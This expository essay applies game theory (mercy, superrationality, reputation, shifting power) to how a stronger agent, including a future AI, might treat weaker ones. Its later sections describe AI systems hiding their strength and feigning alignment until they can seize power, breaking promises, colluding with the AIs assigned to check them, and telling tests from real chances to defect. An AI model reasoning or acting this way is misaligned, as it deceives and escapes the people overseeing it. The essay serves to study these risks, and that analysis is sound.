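Suppose a machine has resources worth 1,000 and would give up 1 of that by sparing the humans. It thinks there is a 1% chance that it will meet a stronger judge, and that mercy would cut its chance of then losing everything from 80% to 30%. The expected gain from mercy is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, which is more than the 1 it gives up, so it spares them. If mercy would only cut the chance of losing everything from 80% to 75%, the expected gain is only 0.5, and it does not spare them.

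Patience matters too, because the machine loses something by restraining itself now and gains only when it meets the judge later. At a discount factor of 0.99 per round, a gain of 5 is worth about 1.8 now if the meeting is 100 rounds away, and about 0.7 if it is 200 rounds away, which is less than the machine loses through restraint.

Growing richer has two opposite effects on the calculation. The machine has more to lose, while sparing a small population takes no more resources than before. But a machine that has outgrown everything it knows of is less likely to have a superior. If it became certain that it had none, p would be zero and the argument would give it no reason for mercy.

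The hardest quantity to estimate is d. Mercy might make a difference because a judge examines the player's record and responds to it, but in that case the player only needs to seem merciful when a judge might be watching. Hidden observers of the kind Good described would make that difficult, since the player could never tell when it was alone. A later judge could at least check whether the weaker players were still alive.

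### Reasoners who decide alike

Mercy could also matter to a judge that knew nothing of the player's past, if the two reasoned in the same way. This version of the argument relies on superrationality, which Hofstadter (1985) explained in *Metamagical Themas* through an experiment. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once, to cooperate or defect, and to use that choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars, so each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

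Hofstadter compared the problem to dividing 507 by 13. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If pure reasoning settles what to do in the dilemma, all twenty players will reach the same answer, so they will get $57 each if they all cooperate or $19 each if they all defect. Each should therefore cooperate. Besides being intelligent, every player must rely on the others to see that they are all in the same position, and to rely on everyone else to see it too.

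Hofstadter's friends did not behave this way. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. Axelrod, who had run the computer tournaments, defected without qualms because the game had only one round. Some of the six had reasons that Hofstadter didn't accept. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to report that he had defected.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player is not exactly like you. If the other player will make the same choice as you with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation treats your choice as evidence of the other player's. Many game theorists reject that step, arguing that your choice cannot change the other player's.

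Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies Hofstadter's idea, which concerned equals who could all help each other, to players who can help only those below them. In its "donation ladder", the players stand in a long line, and each can either give $5 to the person below her or keep $2. They all think alike, and none of them knows her place in the line. Nobody can repay the person above her, so ordinary reciprocity gives no reason to be generous. But if the person above is 80% likely to make the same choice as you, your chance of receiving $5 is 80% if you give, rather than 20%, an expected gain of $3 for the $2 you give up.

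The arrangement fails if the players know their positions in the line. The first player has nobody above her, so she keeps the $2, and each player after her then stops being generous in turn, as in backward induction.

Oesterheld describes a universe of civilisations that have developed at different times and mostly conceal themselves, so that none knows which is the strongest. One of them discovers a primitive neighbour, and its advisers recommend destroying the neighbour and taking its resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader they are advising has good reason to refuse if the civilisations reason alike, because a stronger civilisation may face the same decision about this one. If all of them advertised their power, the strongest would learn that it had no superior, and would have no reason to hold back unless it had already committed itself to restraint. Some decision theorists favour agents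 that always follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their own position, and such an agent would be generous even if it knew it was the strongest.

An agent without such a policy could still be generous at the top if it wasn't sure it was at the top. In the donation ladder, it would have to believe there was at least a two-in-three chance that someone was above it, because $2 is a lot to give up for a chance at $5. If it had to give up only a thousandth of what it might gain, as in the machine's case, a one-in-600 chance would be enough.

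This version of the argument also removes the incentive to fake mercy. A player that fakes it has evidence that similar, more powerful players are faking it too, so Oesterheld concludes that only sincere efforts to help are worth anything.

But the correlation has to hold between the stronger player and whatever is above it, and there is little reason to expect this of agents with different origins. Oesterheld expects many kinds of agent to arrive at similar decision theories whatever their goals, because a decision theory covers how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Even so, two agents with the same theory could apply it differently to a weaker player. The weaker the correlation, the larger the benefit has to be to justify giving. At 60% agreement, the ladder's $5 gift is worth only $1 to the giver, less than the $2 it costs her, so she should keep her money.

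The argument also protects fewer creatures than Good's rule does. Oesterheld holds that players can safely refuse to help anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, since everyone who does will know that the exclusion won't apply to them. By that test, a machine might owe nothing to most of Hofstadter's friends. Oesterheld treats similarity as a matter of degree, so people might still get some consideration. But Hume's creatures would have to reason in the right way to gain any protection, whereas Good's rule would protect them simply because they are weaker.

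Greater intelligence does not make this kind of cooperation safer either. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is better only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to do so. A player who feels a slight doubt will realise that the others probably feel it too, which increases the doubt, and Hofstadter thought that smarter players would decide to push sooner than slower ones. The ladder is less fragile, since each player depends only on the one above, but a highly capable player would still quickly see the reasons why the player above it might not be generous.

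### Why a judge would reward mercy

A judge might instead reward players that used their resources efficiently, and regard the upkeep of a useless population as waste. In the earlier example, the chance of a judge that favoured mercy was worth 5 to the machine. If a judge that punished mercy to the same degree were half as likely, the net gain would be 2.5, still more than the 1 the machine gives up by showing mercy. If the two judges were equally likely, their effects would cancel out and the machine would not show mercy.

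There is some reason to think that a judge that favors mercy is more likely than one that punishes it. Good's argument gives a judge that fears being judged itself a reason to favor mercy, and no similar argument would lead it to punish mercy. It might try to limit its mercy to players above some level of strength. But Oesterheld warns that anyone who looks for a self-serving rule of exclusion should expect others to do the same. A machine that set the threshold just above human strength should therefore expect a stronger agent to set one that excludes the machine.

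The judge's incentives are still a weak point. If it spared everyone, cruel players would do as well as merciful ones and nobody would have a reason to behave. It has to treat cruel players worse, but by the time it meets them their cruelty is in the past, and punishing them may bring it nothing. It would have a reason to punish them if it wanted a reputation, had bound itself in advance, or thought that its own superior rewarded judges who punish cruelty. The last reason depends on another judge, whose incentives are open to the same doubts.

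A player can also reason about judges it has only imagined. In the short story *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), a new superintelligence tries to negotiate with its own model of the oldest one. The negotiation can be no more reliable than the model, so a player that misjudged what its superiors wanted might spare the wrong creatures or none.

Imagined judges cause the most trouble when the stakes are unlimited. A judge with one chance in a trillion of existing would then outweigh everything else if its punishment were severe enough, and a player could invent such a judge to justify any conduct. Limiting L to what the player could really lose avoids this, but the judge then matters only if p is large enough, which with the machine's figures means at least one in 500.

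### When a trace of concern is enough

The stronger player might also spare the weaker ones because it cares about them slightly. If it gives their welfare a small weight w, and being left alone is worth B to them, it will spare them whenever w × B is greater than what it loses by doing so, even without a judge. This is close to Hume's duty of humanity, except that Hume was writing about people, who usually have some sympathy to begin with.

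In 2023 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated online whether a machine that had taken control of the world would care about weaker agents at all. Christiano argued that a tiny amount of care would be enough, such as a willingness to use a trillionth of its resources to respect the preferences of weaker agents that already existed. People show at least that much concern for many creatures they have no use for, and he saw no good reason to be confident that a machine would show none. Soares replied that respect for existing people's preferences is a very particular goal, and only one of countless things a machine might want a little. A very powerful machine with something loosely like kindness might satisfy it through arrangements that no human would choose.

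How much a trillionth of the machine's resources could provide depends on how far the machine has spread. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that controlled only the Sun's output would have to give up about 450 times Christiano's trillionth to leave the Earth its daylight. If it controlled a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, a trillionth would be a tenth of one star's output, enough for about 200 million Earths. So the argument is weakest early on, when the machine is confined to one solar system and may still be fighting for control of it.

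Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not hand over $77 merely because he can afford it, so being able to spare something easily is not in itself a reason to give it. But Christiano thinks the machine may have a slight motive to give, and a rich man who cared slightly about a stranger might well give him $77.

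A slight concern for humans could still fail to protect them if the machine added up everything it valued and chose the largest total. If it gave human welfare a weight of one trillionth, it would take the Earth's sunlight if that produced enough paperclips, however many it already had. The argument is stronger for a machine that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for each of its concerns, or that values each extra paperclip less than the last.

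The kind of concern a stronger player has for weaker ones matters as much as the amount. If it has only a researcher's interest in them, it could satisfy that interest by keeping a small sample. Good imagined humans finding robots on the far side of the Moon and deciding they were a danger to colonists. He thought we would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few in captivity for research. He also suggested that humanity might already be living in a galactic zoo, as material for doctoral theses, and that we shouldn't complain, since a preserve is better than a jungle.

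## Reputation against a long line of short-lived opponents

Even a player with no superior to fear may care what the next weaker player expects of it. Suppose it meets a long line of weaker players, each only once. None of them can reward or punish it later, but each can find out how it treated the earlier ones. It may then treat one player well or badly to influence the later ones.

### Selten's chain store

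The economist Reinhard Selten published the standard example in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local challenger could open a competing shop. The challengers decide one after another, knowing everything that has happened so far. In Trockel's version (*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, 1986), the chain gets 5 and the challenger gets 1 if the challenger stays out. If the challenger enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

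In the last town, the chain has no later challengers to deter, so it has no reason to fight. By backward induction, the same holds in every earlier town, so every challenger enters and the chain never fights. Its total payoff is 40.

Fighting early looks much better. A price war costs the chain 2, and each challenger who stays out afterwards adds 3 to its profit. Trockel imagines a chain that fights the first seven challengers and so keeps out the next nine, earning 45 from those nine towns alone.

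Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the induction but would not have followed it. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote him as saying he would try deterrence if he were the chain. In his experience, people with mathematical training agreed that the argument was valid but refused to act on it. The induction is just as odd for the challengers. In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st of 1,000 challengers should do after watching the chain fight the first hundred. According to the induction, the challenger should enter and expect the chain to share.

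Selten's own explanation was that people make decisions at several levels of rationality and do not always act on the highest. This explanation, like others that rely on limited reasoning, fits a far more capable player poorly. In 1982 two pairs of economists found an explanation that works even for players who reason perfectly.

### A small doubt about the firm

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having challengers think there is a small chance, p, that the firm enjoys fighting. Otherwise the firm is ordinary and gets 0 by sharing, loses 1 by fighting, and gets a, which is greater than 1, when a challenger stays out. A challenger gets 0 by staying out. If it enters, it gains b when the firm shares and loses 1 − b when the firm fights, where b is between 0 and 1.

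An ordinary firm will share the market with the last challenger, so only a firm that enjoys fighting would fight. If the challenger thinks it faces such a firm with probability p, and it gains b when the firm shares and loses 1 − b when the firm fights, its expected payoff from entering is b(1 − p) − (1 − b)p = b − p. It stays out if p is greater than b.

Now suppose that two challengers are left and p is less than b. If an ordinary firm always fought at this point, a fight would tell the last challenger nothing, and it would enter anyway. If an ordinary firm never fought, a single fight would prove that the firm enjoyed it, so an ordinary firm would want to fight after all. In equilibrium it fights with a probability in between, just high enough that a fight raises the last challenger's estimate from p to b. For that to happen, the total chance of a fight from either kind of firm must be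 p/b. The second-to-last challenger stays out if this chance is greater than b, which means p > b². Each extra challenger multiplies the threshold by b again, so a challenger stays out when

p > bⁿ,

where n is the number of challengers left, counting itself.

If b = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the fourth challenger from the end stays out because 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 is less than p, but the third from the end enters because 0.5³ = 0.125 is greater than p. With 20 challengers, the first 17 therefore stay out, and an ordinary firm profits from all of them without fighting. When the 18th enters, an ordinary firm fights with probability one third. If it shares instead, the last two challengers know it is ordinary and enter as well.

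The number of challengers who might enter does not depend on the length of the line.

| Chance that the firm enjoys fighting | Challengers who might enter, b = 0.5 | Challengers who might enter, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | last 3 | last 21 |
| 1 in 100 | last 6 | last 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | last 9 | last 65 |
| 1 in a million | last 19 | last 131 |

In a line of 1,000 challengers with b at 0.5, a one-in-a-million doubt keeps out the first 981. But a short line gives the firm little protection when entering is very attractive. With b at 0.9 and a one-in-ten doubt, even the first of 20 challengers enters.

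The firm also needs some patience. Kreps and Wilson show that an ordinary firm gives way at the first challenge if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), because even an endless run of unchallenged towns would then be worth less than what the firm loses in one fight. If a is 2, the discount factor has to be at least a third.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same result by making challengers unsure about something different. In their model, the established firm never gains directly from a price war, but challengers believe there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. As that chance shrinks towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, yet the fear of them still keeps challengers out. A peaceful record is therefore poor evidence that a stronger player is gentle. Milgrom and Roberts do cite real fights,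 however, including shipping lines' use of "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers in the early twentieth century.

A firm's reputation can deter challengers even when all of them know that the firm is ordinary. In a variation that Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom, every challenger knows this, but none is certain that the others do. Each expects the firm to fight it to impress the rest, so each stays out. Weaker players who privately know that a stronger one is ordinary therefore gain nothing from knowing it until the fact is public and everyone knows that it is.

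These results depend on which doubt the weaker players have. Wolitzky points out that a small chance that the firm always shares would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and in 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin proved something close to that for games between long-lived players. The doubt therefore has to come from what the weaker players really believe about the stronger one, because game theory cannot supply it.

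### Cooperation until near the end

A player can also have a reputation for cooperating, as when its opponent thinks it might be committed to tit for tat. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how long cooperation then lasts in a game of known length. Suppose the weaker player thinks there is some chance that the stronger one can only play tit for tat. If the stronger player departs from tit for tat, it reveals that it can play otherwise, and both defect from then on. It therefore gains at most one good round and loses all later cooperation. The weaker player, by cooperating until the other defects, risks one bad round and could gain many good ones. With enough rounds left, both prefer to keep cooperating.

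If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and q is one in ten, their formula implies that an uncommitted stronger player imitates tit for tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both than another, neither defects until 63 rounds are left, so they cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds of a 1,000-round game. If q is one in a hundred, the threshold of 62 rounds rises to 602. Kreps and colleagues describe these limits as loose, so cooperation could last much longer.

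The weaker player may cooperate without believing that the stronger player is committed to tit for tat. In one variation, it knows there is no such commitment, but the stronger player isn't sure that it knows. The weaker player acts as if fooled because it too does better that way. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the 1982 model directly in an experiment, and the model appeared to predict people's behaviour well.

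This works because the weaker player will be there in later rounds. Against one-time opponents who move at the same time as the stronger player, a good reputation is useful only if their best choice depends on what they expect the stronger player to do.

### What a patient player can count on

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general theorem about such games in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. The theorem concerns the fixed action that the long-lived player would choose if it could publicly commit to one, given how its opponents would respond. If the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player always takes this action, then a patient enough player averages at least nearly as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would get from the public commitment.

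In a hypothetical example, a workshop serves one customer after another. Each customer orders either an expensive or a cheap version of a product, while the workshop decides whether to make it carefully. Later customers learn whether it did.

| | Customer orders the expensive version | Customer orders the cheap version |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Workshop is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

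Being careless saves the workshop 1 whatever the customer orders, so in a single sale it is careless, and the customer, expecting this, orders the cheap version. Customers want the expensive version only if they think the workshop is more likely than not to take care. If the workshop could commit itself to taking care, it would get 2 instead of 1.

Now suppose that customers initially see a 1% chance that the workshop always takes care, and that it does take care every time. Wolitzky's short proof, applied to these numbers, shows that at most six customers ever order the cheap version. Anyone who orders it must think the workshop is no more likely to take care than to be careless. When the workshop takes care anyway, the next customer puts the chance that it always does so at least twice as high. Six doublings raise the estimate from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%.

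The workshop gets 0 from those six customers and 2 from everyone else. If the six all come first, it averages about 1.88 a sale at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9 it averages only about 1.06, hardly more than it would get by being careless from the start. Since the workshop could always follow this plan, it must do at least as well in any equilibrium.

The theorem also applies to the chain-store game, where the firm would most like to commit to fighting every entrant. If challengers need at least an even chance of a peaceful response and see a 1% chance that the firm always fights, the same doubling limits the number of entrants to six. In both games the stronger player gains by becoming predictable, but the weaker players benefit only if it wants their trust. The workshop's customers end up with 3 each instead of 1, while the challengers end up with 0 instead of b.

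Even then, the stronger player may treat the weaker ones just well enough to keep them coming, as Thompson's taxing machine does. Pei notes that results of this kind give firm predictions about payoffs but not about behaviour. Suppose customers also think the workshop might be one that takes care at random in slightly more than half of its orders. They would still order the expensive version from such a workshop. Fudenberg and Levine later extended the theorem to random habits like this one, and the extended theorem implies that a patient workshop can secure nearly 2.5 a sale. Its customers then get about 1.5 each, half of what full care would give them.

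### Why a feared player is harder to dislodge

A reputation for good conduct is less secure than one for toughness. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when the players move in turn, because different plans can then look the same from outside. If customers could refuse to order and did, they would never see how the workshop worked, and it could not prove itself. A challenger who stays out doesn't see what the firm would have done either, but the firm wants challengers to stay out.

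The workshop could also have trouble with a customer who came back repeatedly and cared about the future. Such a customer might suspect that the workshop would be careful only until it received an expensive order, and then turn permanently hostile. No number of carefully filled cheap orders would rule this out. A challenger who comes back has less to worry about, because the firm's fighting already holds it down to its security level, and it risks nothing worse by giving the firm what it wants. Wolitzky describes a result by Klaus Schmidt along these lines, which requires the stronger player to be much more patient than the weaker one.

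A lasting challenger can build a reputation too. Kreps and Wilson modelled a firm that repeatedly faces the same challenger and does not know whether that challenger would enter whatever its losses. Each side keeps going at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first. Challengers who play only once have little reason to bear such losses for the benefit of those who follow. The stronger player therefore gains from facing a succession of newcomers, unless they can organise themselves to act as one lasting player.

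### How reputations fade

So far, everyone has seen exactly what the stronger player did. Suppose instead that customers see only how the product turns out. Careful work turns out badly one time in ten, and careless work three times in ten. If customers are 99.9% sure that the workshop always takes care, one bad result lowers that only to about 99.7%. So the workshop can save 1 by being careless and lose almost nothing.

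The workshop faces the same temptation with later orders. If customers assume that a workshop without a commitment is always careless, about 45 careless orders in a row would typically bring them down to even odds that this one is committed, the point at which they stop ordering the expensive version. In 2004 Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that this kind of decline is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. Wolitzky explains that the two main conditions are that any result must be possible after any action, and that the actions must still differ in how often they lead to each result. An uncommitted player then keeps departing, perhaps rarely, from the conduct it has a reputation for, and its opponents eventually become almost certain that it was never committed.

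This does not contradict the earlier theorem. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 gives less than 1% of the total weight to everything after the 500th sale, so it can earn nearly the full value of its reputation before losing it. The harm falls on later customers, who have no share in the early profits. For weaker players who expect to deal with the same stronger player for many generations, its patience is less reassuring than the 1989 result suggests.

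The fading theorem applies only to conduct that a player would want to abandon once its opponents had responded to it, as the workshop wants to be careless once customers trust it. The theorem does not cover the firm's reputation for fighting, because a firm that nobody challenges gets the same payoff whether or not it still intends to fight.

A good reputation can last longer if customers can never be sure whom they are dealing with. Wolitzky describes a model in which new owners might take over at any time, with a small constant probability. Customers then can't tell from past conduct who is in charge now, so the player always has some reason to prove itself again. In another model, customers can see only the recent past. The stronger player exploits them whenever its visible record is clean, and trust collapses, then slowly recovers until the next betrayal. Weaker players with short memories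 would go through this cycle repeatedly.

Some reputations never form because the game ends first. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which a single move can end the relationship, as when a successful attack on a currency brings down the central bank defending it. If the workshop needed six unprofitable sales to earn customers' trust but could afford only three, its patience would not help.

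### Conduct the weaker players cannot judge

Noise slows learning, but customers still learn something from each result. If careful and careless work looked exactly alike, customers would learn nothing, and an uncommitted workshop would have no reason to take care. Their estimates would never double, so the expensive version would never seem worth ordering, and the theorem would guarantee the workshop no more than the 1 it gets by being careless.

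This problem grows with the gap in ability, because a far more capable player is likely to do things that weaker players cannot evaluate, even afterwards. They may be able to tell whether a product arrives on time, but not whether it will fail in ten years. Concern for reputation gives the stronger player a reason to behave well only where weaker players can judge its conduct, and may even give it a reason to neglect the rest, if that frees effort for what they can see.

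Wanting a good reputation can also make conduct worse. In a 2003 model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, a mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, but the motorist can't. Some mechanics replace the engine every time. An honest mechanic who replaces a bad engine looks like one of them, so he is tempted to protect his reputation by doing tune-ups even on cars that need a new engine. Motorists foresee this and stop coming, although the mechanic would have served each of them honestly if he had no future customers to think about.

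A stronger player that wanted trust would therefore give up some of its gains to make its conduct visible. The workshop earns 1 a sale without trust and close to 2 with it, so it would be willing to spend almost half of the higher income on letting customers inspect its work. But the customers would need an inspector who could tell good work from bad and did not depend on the workshop for a living.

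## Agreements made before a shift in power

A workshop needs customers however well it does, but some players outgrow the people they deal with. Such a player may make agreements while it depends on others, then become so strong that they can no longer punish it for breaking those agreements. The last round of the game comes when the growing player decides it is strong enough, not at a time set in advance.

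Suppose the weaker player uses grim trigger in the original prisoner's dilemma. The stronger player's payoff under punishment starts at 1 a round and rises by 0.1 each round as it grows and needs the weaker player less. If the stronger player delays its betrayal by a round, it gives up 2 now but gets 5 in the next round instead of the punishment payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile until the next round's punishment payoff passes about 2.78, so the stronger player betrays in round 18. With a discount factor of 0.99, it betrays in round 20.

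Cooperation lasts until the shift in power only if the weaker player doesn't foresee when the shift will happen. Otherwise, cooperation would unravel backward from that date. The growing player therefore has a motive to hide its strength.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) called this kind of betrayal by an AI system a treacherous turn. While the system is weak, it cooperates, and it gets better at cooperating as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and starts to reshape the world to suit its own values. In Bostrom's story, people have learned from years of experience with cars and military robots that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a new system in a closed environment, get excellent results, and release it. Their evidence is accurate, but they collected all of it while the system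 had good reason to behave.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes the change to the system's capabilities. Below a certain level, the system can't take what it wants by force or stop its operators from shutting it down, so it does best by trading and appearing friendly. Above that level, it has better options, though its values may be the same as before.

A system might mislead its programmers even if it isn't trying to survive. Bostrom imagines one that expects to be replaced by another with similar goals, and that malfunctions in some reassuring way so that the programmers trust the replacement more. A system could also betray people without having planned to from the start. One built to make its sponsor happy might give excellent service until it became clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then, even someone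 who could read its plans would have found nothing wrong with them.

### Why a promise might not help

Humans might try to bargain with an AI system while it is still weak, letting it grow in return for a promise to later devote a good share of the universe's resources to a future they would like. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans should refuse such a bargain.

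The argument starts from the fact that people often keep promises out of honour, even when they would gain by breaking them. The usual explanation is that a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an accurate sense of when one's reputation was at stake. Training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut in an AI system. Without honour, the system would need a practical reason to keep its promises, and once it is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking them.

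Even if the system could bind itself, humans would be unable to tell a real commitment from a false one, and the system might be lying or wrong about what it will become. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. If half the cars on sale work and he can't tell which, he should refuse, and honest sellers lose the sale too. A realistic AI system might resemble a dealer who is honest with mechanics, who can tell whether a car works, and cheats everyone else.

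The point about honour is the least certain. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker systems may keep their agreements, especially if people have trained them to talk like honourable humans. It predicts that they will stop doing so as they grow more capable, and compares their promises to ones an adult made at age four, but an analogy is weak support. A slight preference for keeping its word might also be enough to make a system keep a promise that is easy to keep, much as Christiano argued about slight concern for the weak. The difficulty of telling sincere promises from false ones is more serious, because it would prevent the bargain even with a system that meant to keep it.

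### Cooperation by mutual proof

That difficulty disappears if each player can see how the other makes decisions. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing a single round of the game. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Other programs can't exploit it, but it defects against any program that differs by even one character. FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

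When two FairBots meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this circularity. It holds that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem the statement is therefore provable, and with enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate. They can do this even if they are written in different programming languages. As long as the system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

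FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely exploit them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and exploits unconditional cooperators. A weaker player's cooperation therefore has to depend on what the stronger one will do. If humans would have released any system at all, a superintelligence looking back would see that its release had not depended on their judgment of it.

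Cooperating when unsure what the other player will do is also dangerous. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, determined what happens when a version of FairBot with a limited proof search meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since the FairBot version cannot be exploited, it defects, while the trusting program cooperates and gets nothing.

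Humans can't easily use this method. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. Humans would also have to understand both the young system in front of them and the superintelligence it will become. If the system offered them tools for the analysis, they would have no way to know whether the tools worked.

AI systems may be able to cooperate better with each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models read each other's programs and strategically adapted their own. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency led to more cooperation between programs. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that people assign to check one another might collude instead.

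Partial access to another player's program may achieve nothing. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the equilibria without random choice have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect.

### What good conduct can show

People who can't read a machine's mind have to judge it by its conduct. Suppose they think it equally likely that the machine is sincere and will always cooperate, or that it is waiting for a chance to defect. Both kinds cooperate for now, so the chance that the machine is sincere stays at 50% no matter how many good rounds people see. The workshop's customers could learn from its record because an uncommitted workshop might have been careless with any order, whereas a machine waiting for its chance would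 not make such mistakes.

A good record nearly rules out a machine that is too reckless to wait. Suppose people start with a 40% chance that the machine is sincere, a 40% chance that it is waiting to defect until it has more power, and a 20% chance that it is reckless and defects in half of all rounds. Ten good rounds nearly eliminate the reckless kind, and the chance of sincerity rises to about 50% and stays there.

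*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of its model Claude to see whether it would hide its goals. During testing, the model decided to "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would without such training.

A test can tell a sincere machine from one waiting for a safe chance to defect only if the two would act differently in it. The machine therefore has to believe that it could defect safely when in fact it could not. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely at first and a sincere machine always passes. If a waiting machine would defect in nine out of ten such tests, passing one raises the chance that the machine is sincere from 50% to 91%. If it would defect in only one out of ten, passing raises the chance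 to just 53%. Telling a language model that it has reached the last round of a game is a mild test of this kind.

Whether a machine waiting to seize power acts on an apparent opportunity depends on how often people test it with fake ones. Suppose a successful seizure is worth 5,000 to it, continued peace is worth 3,000, and getting caught leaves it with nothing. It will then act only if it thinks the opportunity is more than 60% likely to be real. If it knows that people run many tests, it will hold back from real opportunities as well, so frequent testing could deter it without ever exposing it. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter a player in this way only if it can't distinguish tests from real situations. Tests also don't deter a machine so strong that getting caught wouldn't harm it. And they would not catch Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing system before it thought of implanting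 electrodes in its sponsor's brain.

A machine could instead try to show that it can be trusted by giving up something it would need to break the agreement later, such as its ability to resist shutdown. But the humans would have to be sure that it had given this up. A machine clever enough to help build strong safeguards could also build in a way around them.

### Treaties that outlived the balance of power

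Europeans colonising North America made treaties with many native peoples. Once those peoples could no longer resist, the colonisers broke some of the treaties and drove them from their land. *If Anyone Builds It* treats these betrayals as moves in the last round of a repeated game. Retaliation had become unlikely, and any damage the colonisers expected to their reputation did not stop them. European states already did not fully trust one another, so they had no spotless record to protect.

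The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that settlers tended to bargain for land when fighting for it was burdensome and to take it when fighting became less so. On their account, the growth of a standing army contributed to the change because settlers no longer had to do the fighting themselves.

In eighteenth-century Bengal, the bargain itself shifted the balance of power. Britain's East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become its ruler. The company kept that promise, but in doing so it overthrew the ruler who might have restrained it, and it soon effectively governed Bengal. Mir Jafar would have needed some protection against what the company could do after it had made him ruler.

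These examples show that betrayal can follow a shift in power, but not how often it does. *If Anyone Builds It* also mentions Europeans who mostly kept their agreements and rulers who generously rewarded their foreign backers. They may have acted out of honour, so their example is reassuring only about a machine with something like honour.

### Bargaining with a rising power

Humans who expect a machine to become more powerful than they are have a reason to attack it first. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, analyses this danger with the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If war would destroy 20% of the pot and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, the expected value of fighting is 40% of the pot for each. Both would do better with an equal split, so some further factor is needed to explain why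 they would fight.

One cause of war is disagreement about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56% of the pot from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems, because test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People may also refuse to believe that a machine could disobey. Each side may bluff, and the other will find it hard to call the bluff.

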